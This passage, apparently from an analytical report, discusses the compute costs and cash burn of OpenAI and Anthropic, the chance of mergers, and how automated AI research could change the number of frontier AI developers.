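OpenAI is the most financially exposed of the leading developers. In February it told investors to expect a compute bill of around $600 billion, and by July its estimate was $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than an earlier forecast. It has also cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Anthropic has more cash, but it also has about $800 billion in compute commitments.

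If either company ran short of money, a merger would be more likely than a closure, because its staff and models would be worth a lot to a richer company. A purchase by Microsoft or Amazon would remove one independent developer without reducing frontier capability. It might leave the number of active frontier developers unchanged, since neither buyer has a leading model of its own.

AI that does research is the hardest factor to include in a count of frontier developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business plan, and the company will lose to its rivals without it. If chips can do the work of researchers, each extra chip becomes more valuable to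 the company with the best model. The leading companies would then have reason to spend far more than past trends suggest.

The same development could help a rich outsider, because a shortage of experienced researchers has been hard to fix with money. A government with plenty of chips and few experts could rent an AI research team if a provider were willing. The June 2026 order shows how quickly the US government could block such a deal.
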